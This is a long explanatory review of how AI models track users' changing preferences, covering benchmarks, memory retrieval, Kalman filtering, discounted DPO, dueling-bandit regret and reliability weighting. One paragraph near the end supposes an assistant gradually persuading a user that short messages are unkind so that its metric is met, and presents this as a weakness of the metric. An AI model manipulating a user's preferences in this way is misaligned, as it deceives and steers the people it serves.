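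It isn't obvious that a fire and an award would make someone prefer plans to stories, so the team tested such inferences. They gave three people the user's earlier preference and her side of the conversation about the event, and asked which of five preferences she would have afterward. At least two of the three chose the intended preference for 87% of 60 questions, and all three did for 70%. Other people therefore find most of the intended changes plausible, but this doesn't show that real users would change in the same way.

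Preferences also seem to change more often in HorizonBench than in life. About 59% of the benchmark's questions concern a preference that has changed, but most individual preferences in the survey did not change much after an event. A model trained to do well on HorizonBench could learn to infer new preferences too readily, and change Noor's messages because of an event that had no effect on what she wanted.

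### How the models did

The main results cover 25 models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. Scores can fall below that rate because the team removed questions with an obvious answer, keeping only those that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the history. Four of those five models were among the 25. With a looser filter, the best score was 73.7%, so the absolute scores partly reflect how the team selected the questions.

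Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points (25.1% against 27.9%, with the difference calculated before rounding). Most of the difficulty therefore did not come from change, since the models often failed to identify a preference that had stayed the same for six months.

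When a model got a changed preference wrong, it chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Nearly all of this excess came from questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions generated by two other models, the rates were 25.7% and 24.6%. The evidence that models tend to choose outdated preferences over other wrong answers is therefore weaker than the overall figure suggests.

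A smaller experiment with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, more directly tested the failure to update. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the team kept only the conversations in the history that expressed the old preference, described the event or expressed the new preference. In another version, they also added one sentence in which the user stated what had changed and what she now preferred.

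| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant material didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra had failed to infer the new preference from the event, because adding an unrelated sentence about clearing out an email inbox barely changed its score.

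The result for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear. The sentence about email raised its accuracy by 4.6 points, so the content of the other sentence may account for only about half of the 11-point gain. With the full history, it scored 76% on the 42 questions where all three human judges agreed on the new preference, so some of its apparent errors on the other questions may be due to debatable answers.

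Even when the user stated her new preference, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time. Some of these errors may occur because some replies don't clearly express the intended preference. When the two models read single replies and named the preference behind each, they matched the intended one only about 82% of the time. But unclear replies leave many errors unexplained, so knowing a preference and choosing a reply that fits it seem to be separate difficulties.

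### Why searching past messages did not help

Assistants can't always read a user's whole history, so many search it for a few relevant messages. Li and colleagues tried this with five of the 25 models, replacing the full history with ten past messages. They selected the messages by matching words, matching meaning or taking the most recent. Every method lowered accuracy for every model. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%.

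Searching for messages similar to the question can miss a preference change, because the message that reveals the change may not resemble the question. Suppose Noor asks for help refusing a loan. The search will find her January request for a short refusal. It will probably miss her March message saying that a friend had stopped speaking to her, because that message doesn't mention loans, refusals or writing style. In HorizonBench, word matching found the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking messages at random.

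Storing summaries didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations as they arrive, and 19.3% with the full history. The two newer models were also asked to read the relevant conversations, take notes on any changed preferences, and answer from the notes. Both did worse than when they answered directly from the conversations, with Gemini 4 Argon falling from 58% to 42%. If a model misses a preference change, its notes will keep the old preference and may omit the event that changed it.

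*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with preferences that expire, such as an interest in cruises that ends after the trip. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired preference in 51% of its answers when it used the memory system Mem0, but in 26% when it used a written profile that it had revised as it read the user's history. AI agents that searched the history themselves relied on it in 37% to 40% of their answers. A search can return a statement about cruises that was true when the user made it, but miss the evidence that the trip is over.

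Some newer memory systems record the change itself. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved the old memory, the new one, the reason for the update and the evidence behind it. This raised accuracy by an average of only 1.5% across tests of changing preferences, software and computer workflows. *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps withdrawn preferences but marks them as withdrawn. In one of its examples, an assistant has to avoid replies that appeal to a withdrawn preference in different words. The assistant needs a record of the preference to recognize those replies, and without the mark it might choose one of them.

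Both systems depend on noticing that a preference has changed, which is easier when the user says so. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore varies both the size of the change and how openly its simulated users signal it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) simulates 99 sessions over four months, in which users change their preferences because of something the assistant did. For instance, an assistant might act without asking and cause a problem that makes the user want to approve such actions in future. The assistant's record of its actions would then be evidence of the change, and a search limited to the user's statements would miss that evidence.

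### Rising and fading interests on social media

Jiang and colleagues also looked for change in what people do online. They extracted 1,554 trajectories from 30 days of records of how people responded to short videos, including likes, long views and skips. Each trajectory showed one simulated user's engagement with one type of content. They classified 77% as reinforced, meaning that the user kept returning to that content, 13% as diminishing, 8% as emerging and about 1% as short bursts.

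These percentages don't measure how often individuals' interests change, because no trajectory follows a single person. The records come from a dataset that Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) built for *GISTBench* to protect users' privacy. They grouped at least ten people with similar interests, pooled their activity, shuffled it to break up patterns over time, and drew random samples to create each simulated user. A fading interest in cooking might mean that two people in the group were less active late in the month, if the original dates survived this process, or it could be an accident of sampling if they didn't. Fostiropoulos and colleagues state that their setup can't detect drifting interests.

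Even a real person's engagement would not reliably show their preferences. Almost 64% of the events in PersonaMem-v3 are skips, and someone may skip a cooking video because they dislike cooking, are in a hurry or have already seen five that day. A long viewing time may mean only that they left the video playing. Jiang and colleagues therefore ignored isolated skips and required repeated evidence before assigning a preference to a user.

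Repeated viewing still reflects the platform's influence, because people can only watch what it shows them. If it responds to one long view with many more cooking videos, the person may watch more of them without liking cooking any more than before. If it stops showing them, an interest that hasn't changed will seem to fade. To distinguish real changes in interest from these effects, researchers would need to know what the platform offered as well as what the person watched, and ideally to vary the offers at random.

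Fostiropoulos and colleagues asked language models to infer the interests of 593 real users from their activity, then checked the results against interests the users had reported in a survey. DeepSeek-R1 was the most precise of the eight models. About 62% of the interests it inferred matched a reported one, and it found 60% of the reported interests. Some mismatches are the model's mistakes. Others may occur because people often watch videos about things they wouldn't call an interest, or because they pursue some interests away from the platform.

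## Updating the model as a preference moves

An assistant that keeps learning from Noor needs a rule for how far each new answer should move its estimate of what she wants. If the estimate barely moves, the assistant will keep writing to suit what she wanted last year, but if it moves too easily, a few careless taps will change the tone of her messages. The right amount depends on how fast her preference drifts and how noisy her answers are, and statisticians can calculate it exactly for a single preference measured on a scale.

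### How far one answer should move the estimate

Suppose Noor rates once a week how much she prefers gentle messages to short ones, with 0 for indifference and higher numbers for gentle. Each rating is her true preference plus a random error with variance $s$ (the noise). Between ratings, her true preference moves up or down by a random amount with variance $v$ (the drift). The **Kalman filter** is the most accurate way to track a quantity that behaves like this. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use it to describe how people and animals learn from rewards. It repeats three steps:

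1. The current estimate is $m$, and its error has variance $w$. By the time of the next rating, Noor's preference may have moved, so the variance grows to $w + v$.
2. The new rating $y$ has an error variance of $s$. The best average of two independent measurements weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the new rating gets the weight $\alpha = (w + v) / (w + v + s)$.
3. The estimate becomes $m + \alpha (y - m)$, and its variance falls to $(1 - \alpha)(w + v)$, which is the same as $\alpha s$.

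After many ratings, the variance $w$ settles at $\alpha s$, because each week's drift adds as much uncertainty as the new rating removes. Putting $\alpha s$ in place of $w$ in step 2 gives $\alpha^2 = (v/s)(1 - \alpha)$, and solving for the weight gives:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{q^2 + 4q} - q}{2} \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{v}{s}$$

The weight therefore depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. The table shows the weight in three cases and how each weight changes an estimate of 2 when Noor gives a rating of 5.

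| Noise variance | Drift variance | Weight on the new rating | New estimate | Ratings until an old one counts half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 3.9 | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 14 |

With no drift, the weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives the plain average of all her ratings. With a drift variance of 0.01, they start almost the same but level off near 0.10 after about 20 ratings.

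The filter is designed for many small movements, so it is slow to follow a sudden one. If Noor loses a friend and her preference jumps by 4 points, an estimate with a weight of 0.10 covers just over half of the jump after seven ratings and just over 90% after 23.

### Noise and drift call for opposite adjustments

If Noor's ratings start to vary more, she may be answering carelessly or changing her mind. The assistant should give each new rating less weight if she is being careless and more if she is changing her mind. If her drift variance is 0.01 but the assistant uses the weight of 0.62 that suits a drift variance of 1, its average squared error is nearly five times what it would be with the right weight. If her drift variance is 1 but the assistant uses the weight that suits 0.01, the error is more than seven times what it would be with the right weight.

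In simulations by Piray and Daw, more drift and more noise both made observations more variable, but drift raised the correlation between successive observations while noise lowered it. The changes from one rating to the next show why. If a random error makes one rating too high, the rating goes up and then usually comes back down, so noise tends to make successive changes go in opposite directions. Random drift does not. If drift between ratings has variance $v$ and the noise in each rating has variance $s$, the changes have variance $v + 2s$, and the covariance between one change and the next is $-s$.

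The variance of the changes in a user's ratings and the covariance between successive changes are enough to recover both the noise and the drift. Suppose the variance is 3 for each of two users. If the first user's covariance is −1, the noise and drift variances are both 1, and new ratings should get a weight of 0.62. If the second user's covariance is −1.5, the noise variance is 1.5 and there is no drift, so the assistant should average all of that user's ratings. With only 20 ratings each, however, the assistant couldn't reliably tell these users apart, because their correlations between successive changes are −0.33 and −0.50 and the standard error is close to 0.2.

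Piray and Daw built a model that estimates noise and drift together. Many earlier models of learning estimated only drift and treated noise as known. Those earlier models attribute extra noise to drift, so they give new observations more weight when they should give them less. An assistant built on one of them would follow Noor's answers most closely in the weeks when she was most distracted.

The problem is harder when people choose between two replies. Ratings with the same average can be more or less noisy, but when there are only two possible answers, the chance of picking A also determines how much the answers vary. Measuring that variation therefore adds no information, and developers have to rely on the order of the answers, as the hidden Markov models described earlier do.

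### Windows and discounts

Reward models learn from thousands of choices about different replies, so developers usually replace the Kalman filter with a simpler rule. A **sliding window** keeps the most recent answers and drops the rest. An **exponential discount** multiplies each answer's weight by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, at every later step. A Kalman filter whose weight has leveled off also discounts exponentially, with $\gamma = 1 - \alpha$, so choosing a discount amounts to guessing the ratio of drift to noise. A factor of 0.95 per answer suits a drift variance of about 0.3% of the noise variance, and a factor of 0.5 suits one of 50%.

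Discounting older answers helps with drift but can turn noise into an apparent preference. Noor's four answers were A, A, B, B and Tom's were A, B, A, B, so the plain Bradley-Terry model gave both a gap of 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four answers get weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Noor's gap becomes −1.4, which is much closer to the −2 she would have reached if her preference had really drifted. But Tom's gap becomes −0.7. If he is indifferent, this apparent preference for B arises only because his last answer was B.

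Old answers can still be worth keeping when a preference moves. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the average of all a person's answers with their latest answer alone, assuming that the preference moves steadily in one direction. The average lags behind the preference but has little noise, while the latest answer hardly lags but has the full noise of a single answer. For a person who has given 20 answers with a noise variance of 1, the paper's formulas imply that the plain average is more accurate as long as the preference moves by less than about 0.09 points per answer, or almost 2 points over the whole history.

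*LATTE* forecasts a person's next state from the order of their past reviews. It first subtracts what similar people wrote about the same product, so that a change of product doesn't look like a change in the reviewer. On Amazon reviews, its texts overlapped more with what the person wrote (0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1) than texts based on a static profile did (0.219). Overlap in wording is only indirect evidence about preferences.

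Other systems run both a fast average and a slow one. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) blends a sliding-window average with an exponential average and treats a large gap between them as a sign of change. It divides the gap by a measure of how much the two averages vary, so an erratic user needs a larger gap to trigger an update. The system measures preferred length and density of information from the assistant's own replies, so if the assistant has been writing briefly, the system will record a preference for brevity. The tests used questions about facts from long conversations, so they don't show whether the system can follow a change in preference.

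### Discounting in the training of language models

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) brought exponential discounting to language models. In its time-varying Bradley-Terry model, the score of each reply depends on the date $t$, so $r_A$ and $r_B$ in the standard formula become $r_A(t)$ and $r_B(t)$.

The aim is to find the scores that hold now, at time $T$. The method fits them to all the comparisons but multiplies the loss from a comparison made at time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$:

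$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \, \log P(\text{chosen over rejected at time } T)$$

With a factor of 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one, and one from 100 steps ago counts less than 1% as much. As the factor approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary loss.

Son and colleagues applied this discounting to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply a score that depends on how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the starting model is. The discounted version, NS-DPO (for "non-stationary"), changes only how much each comparison counts, so it is easy to add to existing training code.

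They tested it on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using data in which they had simulated a change over 100 time steps:

- **Gradual change in opinions.** The labels started out matching survey answers from the United States and shifted step by step to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard DPO. Simply adding the date to each prompt hardly helped.
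- **Sudden change in labels.** One reward model supplied the labels at first, and a different one took over at step 51, 66 or 81. When the switch came late and nearly all the labels flipped, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When 70% or fewer of the labels flipped, the two methods did about equally well.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favored the more helpful reply and later the safer one. With a gradual change, NS-DPO was more than 10 points ahead.

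Standard DPO does worst when the change is recent, because most of the data still reflects the old preference. But these datasets simulate change by switching from one country's opinions to another's, or from one reward model to another. No person in them changed their mind, and the switches are much larger than the small, slow changes that long-running surveys find in individuals.

In the helpfulness and safety data, the team also set the discount with a formula that uses the true date of the change, which developers wouldn't normally know. The formula gives a factor of 0.91 for a change at step 50 and 0.77 for one at step 80. A small synthetic experiment suggests that the exact value may not matter much, since accuracy stayed above 80% for factors from 0.5 to 0.97. In the same experiment, a sliding window was more sensitive to its length. It worked best when it covered only the period after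 the change had ended, and a longer window included conflicting answers.

Son and colleagues also found that NS-DPO matched standard DPO when nothing changed, and concluded that using it does no harm when drift is uncertain. That may be true only with plenty of data. A discount factor of 0.95 over 100 steps leaves about as much information as 39 equally weighted steps. A team with 10,000 comparisons can tolerate the loss, but if Noor has answered only 100 questions, the equivalent of 39 answers is very little.

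Son and colleagues proved a limit on the method's error, but setting the discount to achieve it also requires knowing a cap on the total drift in advance. With that cap held fixed, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many in standard results for fixed preferences. Researchers are still revising the mathematics of discounting. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a family of models that includes logistic ones like Bradley-Terry. It notes that other researchers had to correct an earlier analysis of the simpler linear case, and that their correction didn't cover the wider family.

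### What a single discount forgets

Son and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset and left learning during use to future work. Later methods do learn during use, and they also try to avoid a weakness of discounting, which forgets everything at the same rate.

Suppose Noor has judged 400 pairs of replies. Her answers show that she wants sources for factual claims, dislikes jargon and prefers short messages. Then she comes to prefer gentle messages, but nothing else changes. A discount of 0.95 per answer lets the model follow her new taste in messages, but it also cuts her 400 answers to the equivalent of 39. This roughly triples the standard error of every preference, including her unchanged preference for sources. The assistant may start leaving out sources because of a few stray answers, or ask her again about preferences she settled long ago.

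*SIFT* (2026) describes how unevenly people's behavior can change at Airbnb, a site for booking places to stay. Most guests' most-used search filter changed between two separate years. Some guests kept the same type of filter but raised the minimum number of bedrooms or beds. Others began using a filter they had never used before, such as a guest whose most-used filter became the one for cribs after a year without any use. Discounting old behavior slowly would take too long to reflect a new baby, while discounting it quickly would lose the guest's other habits. Filters also reflect the needs of a particular trip. A guest who needs six beds for a family reunion and one for a work trip hasn't changed preferences, so the assistant should remember both needs.

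*PEARL* is designed to forget only outdated evidence. The system chooses which language model's reply to show a user, then receives the user's rating. It tracks how much evidence it has for each combination of features. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about that reply's features and leaves the rest unchanged. If a user who used to like long, formal replies suddenly rates one badly, the system will explore alternatives to that kind of reply while keeping its estimates for unrelated ones.

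The paper tested this on the PRISM ratings, with simulated changes in users' preferences. When a moderate number of users' preferences changed, *PEARL* scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything equally. When no preferences changed, it did about as well as always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating.

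The trigger reacts to noise as well as change. Errors above a person's average are common even when their preferences are constant, and the trigger fired in about 40% of interactions. A false alarm does limited damage, because small errors restore only a little uncertainty and later answers remove it. Still, the trigger can fire on one surprising answer, which doesn't show that a preference has changed for good.

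### Learning only from the surprising answers

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, use surprise to decide which new examples to learn from. Their system gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a shared language model to that person's writing. When a new batch of the person's texts arrives, it scores each text as follows:

$$\text{score} = \log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{adapted}} + \log p_{\text{base}}$$

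Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the average probability per token that the original model assigns to the text, and $p_{\text{adapted}}$ is the same average for the model with the user's adapter. The first two terms are high when the adapter has made the text harder to predict, which suggests that the user is writing in a new way. The last term is low for garbled text, which any model would assign a low probability. The invented numbers below show how this works.

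| New text | $\log p_{\text{base}}$ | $\log p_{\text{adapted}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's familiar style | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Well written, in a new style | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Garbled | −6.0 | −6.2 | −5.8 |

The system updates the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It then stores up to 50 texts from these and earlier selections that the updated adapter still predicts poorly, and it can look them up when it writes something new.

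Kim and Kim tested the system on abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers. They divided each person's texts by date into five periods. To isolate the effect of selection, they updated adapters on different parts of each new batch. They then measured how many words the adapted model's text shared with what the person wrote next.

| Texts used for updating | Abstracts | Reviews |
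|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

Training on only the most surprising texts helped with abstracts, but half of the improvement over training on everything came from using fewer texts. With reviews, the surprising texts were hardly better than a random selection. An adapter trained on all the texts from the latest period alone scored 0.319 on abstracts, close to the selective method, so repeated training on a growing history may have been much of the problem. Looking up stored texts helped more than selection did, raising the score on abstracts from 0.324 to 0.351.

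It is also unclear how much of the change in these texts was a change in preference. Texts from the last period differed from those in the first by about two to seven times as much as random samples of the same person's writing differed from each other. But some of that difference may come from researchers moving on to new subjects and shoppers buying different products. Kim and Kim say they don't assume every difference over time is a change in preference, and they warn that temporary noise or an abrupt change of topic can produce "false drift". The score can't distinguish false drift from a real change, because it is calculated for each text separately and doesn't depend on whether later texts continue in the same direction. One furious message from Noor after a bad day could score as highly as the first of many such messages.

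*PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers each day, takes the opposite approach and waits for repeated signs in a consistent direction, such as several selections or close reading, before changing a reader's profile. It also limits how far a topic's weight can move in one round. If the limit were 0.05 a day, a topic would need at least six days to rise from 0.10 to 0.40, however strong the evidence. This keeps a passing curiosity from distorting the profile, but it makes the system slow to adapt when a reader suddenly changes fields.

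Most changed answers in survey panels don't last, which is a reason to wait when the system has to infer a change from behavior. When a person states a change outright, as Noor might after losing a friend, the system has little reason to make her repeat it for a week before updating.

### Dueling bandits and regret

The methods so far have been tested in experiments but come with few guarantees. Mathematicians can prove how well a learner will do in a simplified version of the problem, called a **dueling bandit**. The learner has $K$ options, such as different ways of writing a refusal. In each of $T$ rounds, it shows a person two of them and gets only the person's choice as feedback.

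The learner's **regret** in a round is the average margin by which the best option would beat the two it showed:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{(P(\text{best over } a) - 0.5) + (P(\text{best over } b) - 0.5)}{2}$$

If the best option would beat one of the two options shown 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the regret is the average margin above 50%, or (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. Regret is zero only when the learner shows the best option as both options, and then the person's choice reveals nothing. The learner must therefore accept some regret to find out which option is best, and again later to check whether it has changed.

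When preferences change, a learner's measured performance depends on what it is compared with. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) illustrates this with two options. Suppose Noor always picks short messages in the first 500 rounds and always picks gentle ones in the next 500. **Static regret** compares the learner with the best single option over all 1,000 rounds. A learner that shows only short messages has no static regret, because each option was best half the time. Only **dynamic regret** penalizes this learner for failing to keep up. It compares the learner with whichever option is best in each round, and here it is 250, because the learner loses 0.5 in each of the last 500 rounds.

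No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences change arbitrarily in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much change there is. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measured it in two ways. $S$ is the number of times the choice probabilities change. $V$ is the total size of the changes, adding up the largest change in any probability from each round to the next. If the chance that Noor picks a short message slides from 70% to 30% over 400 rounds, that adds 400 to $S$ but only 0.4 to $V$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that total regret can be kept to about:

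$$\sqrt{S K T} \qquad \text{or} \qquad V^{1/3} K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$$

They also proved that no method can do better than this in the worst case. With a fixed number of switches, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles the total regret, so the average per round halves. If the person's preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the number of switches $S$ grows along with the number of rounds $T$, and the average regret per round never approaches zero.

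The algorithm raises an option's weight when it wins. After every round, it also gives each option a small share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly if tastes change. The algorithm reaches its best bound only if $S$ or $V$ is given in advance. If $S$ is not given, the bound worsens to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is three times as large with nine switches. In simulations with up to a million rounds, the algorithm did only slightly better than an older method designed for static regret.

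### Tracking change without knowing how much to expect

Developers can't know in advance how often Noor will change her mind. Kleine Buening and Saha removed the need to know this with an algorithm that keeps a list of good options and drops any that clearly lose. At random times, it retries the dropped options in case one has become the best. When no good options are left, it starts over. The retries serve the same purpose as the repeated deliveries that Chan and colleagues used to help someone who was still learning what they liked.

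The algorithm's guarantee also counts only changes in which option is best. If $S^*$ is the number of these changes, the total regret is about $K\sqrt{S^* T}$, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For example, if short messages always win 55% of the time and two other styles swap second place every round, $S$ goes up each round even though the assistant should do nothing differently, while $S^*$ stays at zero.

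Some changes in the best option are also too small or too brief to matter. Researchers call a shift **significant** only when every option has built up substantial regret over some stretch of rounds since the last such shift. With three options, an option that trails the best by 0.1 reaches that threshold after 300 rounds. An ideal learner would incur extra regret only for significant shifts, even without knowing their number in advance.

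*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proved that such tracking is possible for some kinds of preferences and impossible for others. Its impossible case has three options, which could be a short reply, a mixed one and a gentle one. Suppose a coin toss decides Noor's mood before each round. In one mood she always picks short over gentle, and in the other she does the reverse. In both moods, the mixed reply is almost level with the other two. Showing it every time would therefore be almost as good as showing her preferred reply, so her changes of mood don't count as significant shifts.

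But the learner can't discover this. Because the moods are equally likely and mirror each other, every pair of replies looks like a 50–50 choice. If the roles of the replies were swapped, so that the short one was safe, the answers would look the same. Suk and Agarwal proved that in at least one such arrangement, any learner's expected regret is at least $T/8$. The example is extreme, but it resembles a constructed preference that depends on what is on Noor's mind that day.

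Tracking becomes possible when preferences meet two conditions in every round. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Under **strong stochastic transitivity**, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Under the **stochastic triangle inequality**, A beats C by at most the sum of those two margins. The coin-toss example breaks the second condition, since short beats gentle by 0.5 while the other two margins are tiny. Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves a regret of about $\sqrt{KLT}$ without knowing $L$, the number of significant shifts. They also showed that this guarantee is impossible in general if either condition is dropped.

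The Bradley-Terry model always meets both conditions. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the probabilities are 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 88% for A over C. Measured from 50%, the margin for A over C is 38 points, which is larger than either of the other margins (23 points) but smaller than their sum (46 points). Developers who use Bradley-Terry are therefore in the favorable case in theory, but real choices may not fit the model. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option. Researchers can then compare options by their Borda score, which is how often an option would beat a randomly chosen rival. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improved on earlier guarantees for this score and removed the need to know the amount of change in advance.

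### What a low regret leaves unknown

For an individual user, these guarantees mostly become informative only after a very long time. The bound from Kleine Buening and Saha includes the cube of the logarithm of $T$. With three options, one change in the best option and an unspecified constant set to 1, the bound after a million rounds is more than 20 times the largest possible regret. The formulas show how regret grows with more change or more rounds, but they don't predict how many bad messages Noor will receive this year.

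The guarantees also cover only whether the learner shows good options. If the choices on Noor's account shift toward gentle messages, a learner can achieve low regret by switching to them. It can do this without distinguishing whether Noor changed her mind, started writing to a more sensitive friend or lent her phone to her sister. But these cases call for different behavior later. If her sister was using the phone, the learner should return to Noor's earlier preferences once Noor has it back.

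Dynamic regret takes each round's preferences as given, so, like the real-time objective that Carroll and colleagues criticized, it doesn't penalize an assistant for changing those preferences. An assistant that gradually persuades Noor that short messages are unkind can then show her gentle ones and incur no regret. And if Noor has no preference and picks at random, every margin is zero, so a learner can have zero regret without detecting that she doesn't care.

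## Deciding which preferences to ask about again

The guarantees for dueling bandits mostly concern learners with thousands of rounds, but Noor may answer only a hundred questions a year. Her developers have to decide how much weight to give her existing answers in training and which region (group of similar comparisons) to ask about next. An old answer's weight should depend on how well it predicts what Noor wants now, and a new question is worth asking if its answer would improve the estimate for long enough to matter. Using one stability score for both decisions would give unstable answers less weight but also direct questions to more reliable regions, even when asking again about an unstable one would be more useful.

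If Noor's taste in messages has drifted, her answers from last year deserve little weight and it is worth asking her again. If she is indifferent, her old answers deserve full weight and new ones would add little.

| What lies behind the answers | Weight of existing answers | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference near indifference | Full, as a soft label | An occasional repeat |
| A settled preference reported carelessly | Reduced to allow for errors | More, to average out the errors |
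| Drift | Lower for older answers | Soon |
| A forming preference | Low for now | After she has tried the alternatives |
| No preference | None | Reworded once, then no more |

### Handling each case

Suppose Noor is nearly indifferent and picks reply A in 11 of 20 comparisons with reply B. If the developers record only the majority choice, training pushes A's score up as if she always preferred it. A **soft label** records the 55% share instead, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is only 0.2. Dropping such pairs because they look inconsistent would be a mistake, since the model would learn only from pairs with a clear winner and have no evidence about which differences don't matter to her.

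If her preference has drifted, the developers can discount her old answers exponentially, as Son and colleagues do, but only in the region that changed. They should then ask several new questions there, because a single reversed answer is more likely to be noise than a lasting change.

When a preference is still forming, an early question mostly measures a first impression. The assistant could instead write both a short and a gentle draft for each of her next few messages, and ask which she prefers after she has seen how her friends respond. Until then it should keep offering both, so that her early answers don't limit what she gets to try.

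If Noor seems to have no preference, the problem may be the question, so it is worth rewording once. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" option, not penalizing people who choose it, and tracking how often they do. For routine content such as greetings, they suggest asking only whether a reply is acceptable. If Noor's answers still depend only on the screen layout after the rewording, the developers should discard them and stop asking.

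### Choosing a training weight

A training weight multiplies the loss from each answer, as a discount for age does. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing the weight on how consistent the person is, how consistently people judge the item, and how little the answers depend on wording, but they don't give an exact formula.

Retests offer one way to set the scale. If preferences are split evenly between two replies and people repeat their choices at a rate of $a$, each answer carries roughly $2a - 1$ times as much information as an error-free one. In the three-day retest of replies written with and without personal memories, this factor is 0.48 for "much better" answers and 0.17 for "slightly better" ones, so a slight preference would carry about a third as much information as a strong one.

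*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept the 291 strong preferences among the 673 judgments that favored one reply and discarded the 382 slight ones. By the estimate above, the slight preferences contained as much information as about 140 strong ones, or roughly a third of the total information. The main results don't include a model that kept them at a lower weight. However, the estimate is based on only 29 repeats of slight preferences and 46 of strong ones, so a slight preference could contain anywhere from almost no information to as much as a strong one.

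Lowering a weight also doesn't make a model less certain in the way developers might expect. If Noor picks A three times and B once, the best-fitting gap is 1.1 whether each answer has a weight of 1 or 0.2. The weight matters only when the model combines her answers with other evidence, usually other people's preferences. Suppose the system starts from an even split among other users and counts that as ten answers. If Noor picks the gentle message 8 times out of 10, the estimate of her preference for gentle messages is 65% at full weight and 55% at a weight of 0.2. The lower weight moves the estimate toward the average user's preference. If developers want the model to treat her preference as unknown, they have to record that uncertainty separately.

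### Does weighting improve the trained model?

The closest test weighted answers by agreement between people, not by one person's stability over time. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the most likely true preference for each pair together with how reliably each annotator reports such preferences.
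2. Remove the pairs for which the most likely answer is a tie.
3. Give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. The weight ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous choice.

They tested the steps separately by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the MultiPref data with DPO. The scores below are win rates against older GPT-4 models on two sets of prompts. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for reply length.

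| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority labels, equal weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary labels, weighted by agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Re-estimated labels, equal weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Re-estimated labels, weighted by agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary labels without the least confident judgments | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the improvement came from re-estimating the labels. Adding weighting to re-estimation raised the result by about one point, but weighting alone hardly changed one score and lowered the other. Part of the benefit may come from removing unclear pairs, because re-estimation raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. But with another model, Qwen2.5, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

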